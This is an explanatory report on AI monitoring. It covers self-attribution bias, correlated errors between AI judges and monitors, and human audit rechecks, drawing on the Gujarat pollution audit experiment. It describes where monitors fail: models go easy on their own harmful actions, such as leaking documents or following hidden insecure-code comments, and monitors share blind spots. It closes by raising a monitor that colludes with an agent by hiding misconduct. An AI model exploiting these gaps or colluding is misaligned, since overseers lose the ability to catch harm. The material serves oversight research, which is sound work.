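When the aim is to catch harm, choosing the right items to review matters more. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three small open models answer mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. They compared two ways of choosing 5% of the answers to review. The first used the model's stated judgment, taken as a probability. The second used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity while it was judging. Across six tests, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points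 more of the wrong answers.

In the test with the largest gain, 6.1% of all answers were wrong. The probe caught 49% of these and the model's own judgment caught 26%. The share of wrong answers among those nobody reviewed is

overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed)

which is 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% without it. Gulati and Wunder could calculate this because they knew the right answer to every problem. A company that reviews only the most suspicious 5% of its agents' work has no such answer key. The probe also needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. After training on one set of problems, it performed worse on the other in every case, and the model's own judgment beat it in five out of six.

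### When an AI labeller saves human reviews

People would have to read about 100,000 items from the low-score pile to find ten harmful ones. An AI labeller with the error rates used above could read the same 100,000 and flag about 110, including nine of the ten harmful ones. People would then read only the flagged items.

If people don't reread the flags, they have to measure the labeller's error rates so that the company can correct the result. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked whether this takes fewer human labels than ignoring the AI and having people review a random sample directly. For the same precision, the ratio of labels needed for direct review to labels needed with an AI judge is

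*θ*(1 − *θ*)(*r* − *f*)² / [*θ*√(*r*(1 − *r*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

Whether an AI judge saves human labels depends on its false positive rate. Suppose 0.1% of content violates the rules and the judge catches 90% of violations. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, direct review needs only 0.79 times as many human labels as using the judge, so direct review is better. If the false positive rate is 0.01%, direct review needs 7.6 times as many.

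That saving may not be achievable in practice, because the formula assumes a supply of known harmful examples for measuring recall. Suppose the company wants to estimate the 0.1% rate to within 0.04 percentage points. Direct review takes about 25,000 labels, and the better judge cuts this to about 3,300. But about 95 of those must be harmful items, and finding 95 by random reading would take some 95,000 reviews. Using planted examples would take less work, provided they were realistic enough.

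Choi and colleagues also tested AI models as judges of each other's answers to exam questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed on a text exam, and none did on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge could reach that accuracy while recognising few of the wrong answers.

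Another approach bases the estimate on a random sample of human labels and uses the AI's labels only to make it more precise. Precision improves only if the AI's labels predict the human ones well. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this approach on workers' ratings of AI responses and found no consistent gain in precision, because the AI judges' ratings explained less than a tenth of the variation in individual workers' ratings.

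Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, had more success by also using AI judges to choose which items people label. Their method uses earlier human labels to learn which items have the least predictable human answers, and sends more of those items to people. Every item has a minimum chance of human review. To estimate how often an AI model's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's, the method needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method. The model and people agreed about 62% of the time, so this result doesn't establish a similar reduction in labels for harm that occurs once in a thousand items.

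In a simulation, Gao and colleagues also tried sending human reviewers the items on which the AI judges disagreed most. This was much less efficient than choosing items at random, because the judges' disagreement poorly predicted where the human answer was uncertain. Judges that share a mistake don't disagree about it. When the researchers made all the judges fail together on about 8% of the items, their own method still gave valid intervals, because these depend on randomly chosen human labels, not the judges' accuracy. But the method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't account for harm that the reviewers overlook.

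## Experiments on monitors that share an agent's errors

A second model can reveal what a monitor misses by reading the same transcripts, but only if it catches things the monitor doesn't. The monitor may likewise share the agent's errors, because the two are often closely related models, as when Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. Experiments have found that a model can be too lenient towards its own actions, and that separate models often make the same mistakes.

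### A model reviewing its own earlier turn

The easiest way to monitor an agent is to ask it about its own work. For example, after the agent writes some code, a developer can ask in the same conversation how risky the code is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer is reliable.

The researchers gave ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI several kinds of task. In one, the models fixed real software bugs, and tests determined whether each fix worked. In another, comments hidden in the code encouraged the models to write something insecure. They also used an email agent that could leak confidential documents, and 200 prepared scenarios involving, for example, phishing emails.

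The models rated the correctness or risk of each action on a ten-point scale. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same reply that contained it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed the hidden comments. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason made no consistent difference.

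Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good bug fixes from bad ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when a follow-up question asked for the rating, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in one reply.

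The bias came from the layout of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and average ratings stayed within about half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect from labels. They had ten models rate sets of story ideas that the models had picked from a common list. On a scale from 1 to 7, sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and sets labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had picked them. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the 0.4 gap is about 7% of this scale and the half point that Khullar and colleagues treated as small is 5% of theirs. Labels may also matter more for story ideas, which have no right answer,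 than for insecure code.

Chae and colleagues found no general preference for a model's own selections without labels, after controlling for quality and excluding two models that gave nearly everything the same score. This supports Khullar and colleagues' recommendation to copy the action into a new conversation before asking about it. Claude Code's classifier runs separately from the agent and doesn't receive its messages, so it probably avoids most of this bias. A new conversation takes more compute than a follow-up question because the model has to process the transcript again.

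### Why tests on fixed examples overstate recall

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of bad actions written by people or by other models. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker on such examples, even when the conversation presented them as the monitor's own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's bug fixes presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The models seem to recognise whether they produced an action.

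A developer could therefore test a self-monitoring agent, get an excellent score and deploy something much worse. Suppose the monitor flags any action with a risk rating of 5 or more. On a fixed set of harmful actions, its ratings average 7 with a standard deviation of 2 and follow a bell curve, so it flags 84% of them. If it rates its own harmful actions two points lower, it flags only 50%. (These ratings are invented.)

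Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully solve this. GPT-5 raised its ratings more for incorrect fixes than for correct ones, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together. A threshold low enough to restore recall would also flag more harmless work.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in a session of several hours is unknown. Khullar and colleagues also point out that the result looks like collusion, although there is no reason to think these models were deliberately protecting themselves.

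### Different models with the same wrong answer

A new conversation can remove the leniency, but a model that misses a vulnerability while writing code may also miss it in review. The obvious remedy is to have a different model do the review. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much models actually differ.

Researchers analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

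Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard accuracy mattered more. According to the fitted model, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss. Sharing a company adds only about 2 percentage points. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.9% of the time, so either would have added almost nothing as a second opinion on the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

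These percentages don't apply directly to monitors. A monitor that must either flag or pass an action can only miss a bad one by passing it, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The important number is how often both miss the same action.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

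similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Where possible, Goel and colleagues used the probabilities models gave each answer, which carry more information than the final choice.

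They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

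Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. But the questions were multiple-choice, and finding sabotage in a long transcript is a different task.

### How often two monitors both miss

Suppose two monitors read every action, and a flag from either one is enough. Harm gets through only when both miss it. Write *m₁* and *m₂* for their miss rates, and *ρ* for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both monitors always miss the same actions. Correlation is defined as

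*ρ* = (P(both miss) − *m₁* × *m₂*) / √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

and rearranging this gives

P(both miss) = *m₁* × *m₂* + *ρ* × √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

If each monitor misses 10% and the misses are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%

The second monitor was supposed to remove nine tenths of the misses, and it removes fewer than half.

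Correlated errors raise the joint miss rate of two monitors by a larger factor when the monitors are more accurate. If each misses 1% of cases, both miss 0.01% when their errors are independent, but about 0.5%, or 50 times as many, when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If two monitors have the same low miss rate *m* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss roughly *ρ* × *m* of cases. Adding a second monitor with a correlation of 0.5 therefore only about halves the misses, however accurate the two monitors are.

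Correlated errors have the opposite effect when a filter rereads only what the monitor flagged. A harmful action then reaches a human reviewer only if both stages catch it, so a filter similar to the monitor discards fewer of the harmful actions the monitor caught. If each stage misses 10% of all harmful actions, 81% would reach the reviewer with independent errors and 85.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

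### Measurements on newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated errors are between AI judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and their average error correlation was 0.56. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among five smaller open-weight models, the correlation was 0.20. Judges from different frontier companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with each other.

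Some of the 0.56 correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, and the judges each made independent errors on 4% of the pairs, their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their correlation 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference answers, but apparently only on the open-weight judges, whose own error rates are so high that a few bad labels would barely change the results. On a second set of questions, the three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.60 but an accuracy of only 71%, so mistakes in the key would have to be much more common to explain that correlation.

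Other studies from 2026 also found shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

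which gives 2.2 for these nine judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote, or better, on every set of questions.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead all forecasters, but the correlation among human forecasters is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

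*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 on 62 tasks, while most of the other models had correlations around 0.90 with each other. Claude and Gemini were also the two best models in the study, which is the opposite of the trend Goel and colleagues found. With 62 tasks, the 95% interval for their correlation is about −0.13 to 0.36, so the two may still share some errors, but far fewer than the rest.

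The evidence on model families is mixed too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs when models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Hossain and colleagues found lower correlations within families than across them on one of their datasets. Whether two monitors share a developer is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will fail together.

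The table applies some of these correlations to two monitors that each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful actions.

| Pair of models | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| One frontier, one open-weight (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 16 |
| Two open-weight (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 28 |
| Two from the panel of nine (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45 |
| Two of GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 60 |
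| Identical | 1 | 100 |

None of these correlations comes from monitors reading agent transcripts, so the last column is only a rough guide.

### What a different reviewer adds

An open-weight monitor would probably miss more than the 10% assumed in the table, where pairing one with a frontier model looks best. The open-weight judges were wrong on about 34% of pairs. If the open-weight monitor had that miss rate, the two monitors would both miss 44 of the 1,000 actions, which is still fewer than the 60 for two frontier models. But a judge that is wrong a third of the time will also flag a great deal of harmless work, and when a flag from either monitor is enough, people or a filter have to deal with all of these false alarms.

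*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 64 of the 150 errors. One of these reviews plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. One reviewer had missed 94 and the other 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The formula gives a correlation of 0.31. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude did, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The main comparison used the best of Claude's three runs. A program determined which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its results.

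A reviewer from another company can also introduce new errors. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. Most of these alarms wrongly flagged a feature or tool mentioned in the work as nonexistent.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on reviewing and correcting each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's share of working programs from 72% to 90%. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's share from 91% to 83%, because it fixed 3 broken programs but broke 13 working ones. A monitor doesn't rewrite the agent's work, so one that wrongly rejected a working program would raise a false alarm instead of breaking it.

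The extra review was also expensive. GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer cost 44 cents and took 112 seconds per problem. Claude alone cost 23 cents, took 86 seconds and solved slightly more problems. For programming, it would have been simpler to use the better model from the start. A company can't do that when monitoring its most capable agent, because it has no better model to review it. Using a competitor's model would usually mean sending it confidential transcripts.

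Companies could choose which agent and monitor to pair by testing the models instead of relying on their names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much smaller two models' texts became when a program compressed them together. Pairs that shared fewer patterns in their writing also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the least similar fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth, but it was still above zero.

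A second monitor can help more if it is a different kind of model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) had models label political texts. Of the texts that at least one of two chatbot-style models mislabelled, 52% were mislabelled by both, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. Their errors overlapped less than half as much with those of RoBERTa, an older type of model built for classifying text. Such a classifier may be worth running beside a large monitor, though it needs labelled examples and could struggle with a long transcript.

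Any two models will share an error if the text they read leaves out the relevant fact, as with the command *make clean*. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), monitors checked payments against different records, and a forged record fooled only the monitors that read it. Requiring approval from monitors with at least two different sources stopped fraud as well as the best vote-counting rule did, but wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% under that rule. For an AI agent, one monitor could read the transcript while another checks the computer's own record of which files changed. Someone would have to collect that second record and keep the agent from altering it.

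### Why disagreements don't show shared misses

When two monitors are used, a natural role for people is to settle their disagreements. Suppose both monitors review the same 1,000 harmful actions and each misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses.

| | Second monitor catches | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor catches | 855 | 45 |
| First monitor misses | 45 | 55 |

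Reviewers who read every disagreement would see 90 of these actions, and they would see another 855 if they also read the joint flags. Both monitors passed the other 55, which look exactly like harmless actions that both correctly passed.

The company also can't work out the 55 from the other three numbers unless it knows the correlation. If it assumes the monitors' errors are independent, it will estimate the missing number as 45 × 45 / 855, or about 2, and conclude that each monitor misses 5% of harmful actions when the real figure is 10%. The estimate of recall from a second reader, described at the start, goes wrong in the same way.

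A fall in disagreements is just as hard to interpret. The monitors may have become more accurate, or a new version of one may have become more like the other. If the correlation rose to 1 and both still missed 10%, disagreements over harmful actions would fall to zero, but joint misses would rise from 55 to 100.

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority was wrong on 280 questions in total, including those 29. People who reviewed all 681 questions on which the judges disagreed could have corrected the other 251 errors, but they would have missed the 29 unanimous ones.

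When harm is rare, most disagreements are about harmless actions. Suppose each monitor at the company with a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, has a 1% false positive rate. Even if their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, the monitors will disagree about some 9,900 harmless actions a day and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. Reviewing those disagreements would again take about 100 people a full day. In Anthropic's trial, people also refused few of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed, so human reviewers may miss the same harmful actions as the monitors.

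People can find shared misses by reviewing a sample of the actions that both monitors passed, or by planting transcripts they know are bad. The two monitors in the table would both miss five or six of 100 planted transcripts on average, compared with one if their misses were independent. If a model similar to the monitors writes the transcripts, it may leave out the kinds of misconduct that neither it nor the monitors would notice.

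## Random rechecks of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Two checkers can miss the same harm because they make the same mistakes. A checker can also find the harm but withhold it because reporting it would be against its interests. The best field evidence on preventing this withholding comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which independent technicians rechecked some of the auditors' readings without warning.

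### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

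But an audit firm that reported violations risked losing its client to a more lenient firm. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old system during the experiment paid about 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

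The auditors' readings looked suspicious because 73% of them fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot) from a boiler, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. When technicians measured the same plants again, only 19% of their readings were in that range. They found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. This suggests that the cluster didn't come from plants cleaning their emissions just enough to pass.

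The technicians also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors have no reason to hide that a plant is unusually clean, so this suggests that some of them wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly. Carbon offsets are a recent example of a market where project developers hire their own auditors. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of the credits issued might not represent real cuts in emissions. They blame both financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* rejects the argument that auditors hired by developers can't be independent, though Verra issues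 such credits and so has a stake. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than either side's argument, because it changed who chose and paid the auditor and then measured the result.

### Four changes at half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in Gujarat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

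- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured the same pollutants in a random 20% of cases, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings the staff would recheck.
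- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had technicians recheck a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors or using the results to judge them. Without these rechecks, the researchers could have compared only what the two groups of auditors reported, and couldn't have told whether a difference came from more honest reporting or from a change in pollution.

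### Fewer false reports, and less pollution at the worst plants

The table compares auditors' readings with rechecks of the same plants in the final season. The percentages for all pollutants are approximate because they come from adding up the effects that Duflo and colleagues estimated.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
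| Particulate readings just under the limit, rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants over the limit, auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| All pollutants over the limit, rechecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |

Auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the rechecks found under the old system, and about 86% as many under the new one. The gap between the violation rates in audits and rechecks shrank from 29 percentage points to 5. Auditors' particulate readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

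Part of the original gap could have an innocent cause. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the rechecks came without warning. But plants under the new system also knew the audit date, so this doesn't easily explain why their gap was so much smaller.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the cut as 28% for air and water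 pollutants together, but the journal article found a clear reduction only in water pollution. (J-PAL is a research network to which all four researchers belong.)

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them started so far above the limit that even a large cut left them over it. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More truthful audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

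The final survey is a limited check on the rest of the data because most of its measurements came from the agencies that had done the rechecks, and any bias in their work could have affected both sets of results.

### Which of the changes worked

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Testing each one separately would have taken many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. For example, an auditor paid from a central fund would still have a reason to please the plant if the plant could choose a different auditor the following year.

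Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling relative to the old one, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more honest, but only if nothing else changed at the same time and the researchers modelled the earlier trend correctly.

The evidence on rechecks alone is weaker. Audit firms with a recently rechecked reading became more accurate at plants under the old system, where rechecks had previously been unknown. The researchers think these firms realised that someone might now check their work there too.

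Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement, and neither can extra income making a firm more careful in general. The difference also suggests that changing the incentives overcame most of any unconscious bias towards clients of the kind Giles and Coglianese describe.

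### When honesty pays more than silence

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) explains why a supervisor might hide what an agent does. The model, published in its final form in 1986, has a principal who wants work done, an agent (here a person or firm) who does it, and a supervisor who can see how well the agent works. In Gujarat, the principal would be the regulator, the agent would be the plant, and the supervisor would be the auditor.

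In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and can receive nothing from the worker, the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the principal can safely base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But once the worker's pay depends on that report, the worker gains if the engineer reports fewer faults, and can share the gain with the engineer. In the simplest version, the engineer's reports then become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

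To prevent this, the principal has to make honesty worth more to the supervisor than silence:

supervisor's income after an honest report − income after silence ≥ the most the agent would pay for silence

If an honest report would cost a plant 50,000 rupees in fines and repairs, the plant would pay the auditor up to 50,000 to stay silent. Leaving the bribe aside, honest reporting therefore has to be worth at least 50,000 more to the auditor than silence. If a higher fine raises the plant's total cost to 200,000, that difference has to be four times as large. A harsher penalty for the agent can therefore make the supervisor less reliable unless the supervisor's incentives change too.

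Gujarat's scheme paid auditors for readings that agreed with a second measurement. This gave them less reason to invent violations than paying them for each violation they reported would have.

The reward for silence can be something other than money. Tirole cites studies of French state organisations in which foremen and engineers protected the workers they supervised. He argues that long relationships help such arrangements form, which is a reason to use outside consultants or move officials between posts. Random assignment in Gujarat had a similar purpose, since auditors could no longer win business by being known as lenient.

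A supervisor can also accept payment for not monitoring at all, a possibility that *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added to Tirole's model. Gujarat's cheap audits resemble this arrangement, because the price often didn't cover the cost of measuring. A search for concealed readings would find nothing if the auditor never took any, but a fresh measurement can expose both concealed readings and skipped measurements.

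### How many reports to recheck

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of someone who might break a rule and an inspector who can check only part of the time. Suppose an auditor gains *G* from a false report that nobody detects and loses *L* if a recheck exposes it. The regulator rechecks a share *q* of reports, and each recheck of a false report exposes it with probability *s*, which is the recheck's recall. On average, a false report is worth

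(1 − *q* × *s*) × *G* − *q* × *s* × *L*

to the auditor, compared with zero for an honest one. Cheating stops paying when

*q* × *s* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a country deciding whether to violate an arms control treaty.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%. Rechecks need to cover 10% of reports if they always expose a false one, or 20% if they expose only half of the false reports they check. Doubling the loss to 180 would cut the required coverage to about 5% with perfect rechecks, but an audit firm can't lose more than it has.

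False accusations weaken deterrence because honest auditors also risk punishment. If a recheck also wrongly condemns 10% of honest reports, and a condemned honest auditor loses the same 90, the required coverage rises from 10% to 11% for rechecks that expose every false report, and from 20% to 24% for those that expose half. Pollution changes from day to day, so a mismatch between two measurements taken ten days apart is weak evidence of dishonesty. Gujarat's scheme reduced this problem by averaging the differences across nine measures of air and water quality.

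The threshold can also show whether the trial's official rewards were large enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing samples cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than not measuring. In the second year, an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit. An auditor who invented every reading would therefore have gained 8,500 rupees per audit without taking any bribe, even if certain to end up in the lowest pay group.

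Auditors probably expected something worse than lower pay. If each false report had an independent 20% chance of exposure, the loss would need to be at least four times the gain, or 104,000 rupees, to deter false reporting. Losing a place in the scheme, or certification altogether, could cost that much. The experiment's rules included no such punishment for inaccurate reports. Yet treatment auditors reported more pollution from the start, so their expectations seem to have mattered. It is unclear how long auditors would keep expecting punishment if nobody ever lost work.

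### Rechecks that find almost nothing

The game implies that the number of violations inspectors find is a poor measure of how many they prevent, which is awkward for anyone who pays for rechecks. Avenhaus describes how Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors on public transport. But if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines.

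If a regulator cuts rechecks whenever they stop finding false reports, auditors will start cheating again and the regulator will have to bring the rechecks back. Neither side settles on one choice in Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections, where inspectors check some passengers at random and some passengers travel without a ticket.

An inspector can do better by committing to a rate in advance. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that when an inspector has a limited number of inspections, committing to a random schedule keeps the other side honest as long as inspections remain. The Gujarat scheme announced its 20% rate but kept the individual visits secret. If it had announced a fixed number of rechecks for the year, an auditor who knew the last one was over could have cheated safely for the rest of the year.

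Rechecks also deter less cheating when auditors can predict some of them. Suppose the regulator rechecks 20% of reports, but auditors can foresee half of the rechecks and report honestly in those cases. Among the other 90% of reports, the chance of a recheck is only 10 in 90, or 11%. With the gain of 10 and loss of 90, that is enough to deter cheating if rechecks expose every false report, but not if they expose only half. Avenhaus describes a similar problem in Munich, where regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

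Deterrence also depends on whether the auditor cares about what it stands to gain or lose. An audit firm responds to pay and the risk of losing its licence, but it would take experiments on AI models to learn whether an AI monitor responds to anything similar.

### Who rechecks the rechecker

The rechecks worked partly because the recheckers had little to gain from lying. They came from colleges certified for a different class of plant, so the plants in the experiment could never become their audit clients. But a plant or an auditor with enough at stake could still try to bribe them. If bribes concealed half of the false reports that rechecks would have exposed, the regulator would need to do twice as many rechecks to expose the same number. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the recheckers might collude with the auditors, which two years of data can't rule out.

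By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and produced about $7,300 in benefits per plant. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted reforms in 2015 based on the trial, and software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave the size of the audit fee, and how it is paid, to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's duties, so companies may still have some power to choose their auditors. Who selects and pays the auditor is equally unsettled for outside audits of AI companies.

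Random assignment is the easiest of the four changes to write into software, but Duflo and colleagues didn't expect it to be enough without the others. If the fee is too low, an assigned auditor still can't afford to take the measurements. If nobody rechecks the readings, the auditor can keep a higher fee without doing the work, or return part of it to the plant.

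## Tests for collusion between an AI monitor and an agent

Auditors in Gujarat had a motive to hide violations because they could lose a client by reporting honestly. An AI monitor has no clients, but it could still detect an agent's misconduct and deliberately not report it. This is *collusion*, even if the two models have no agreement or contact.

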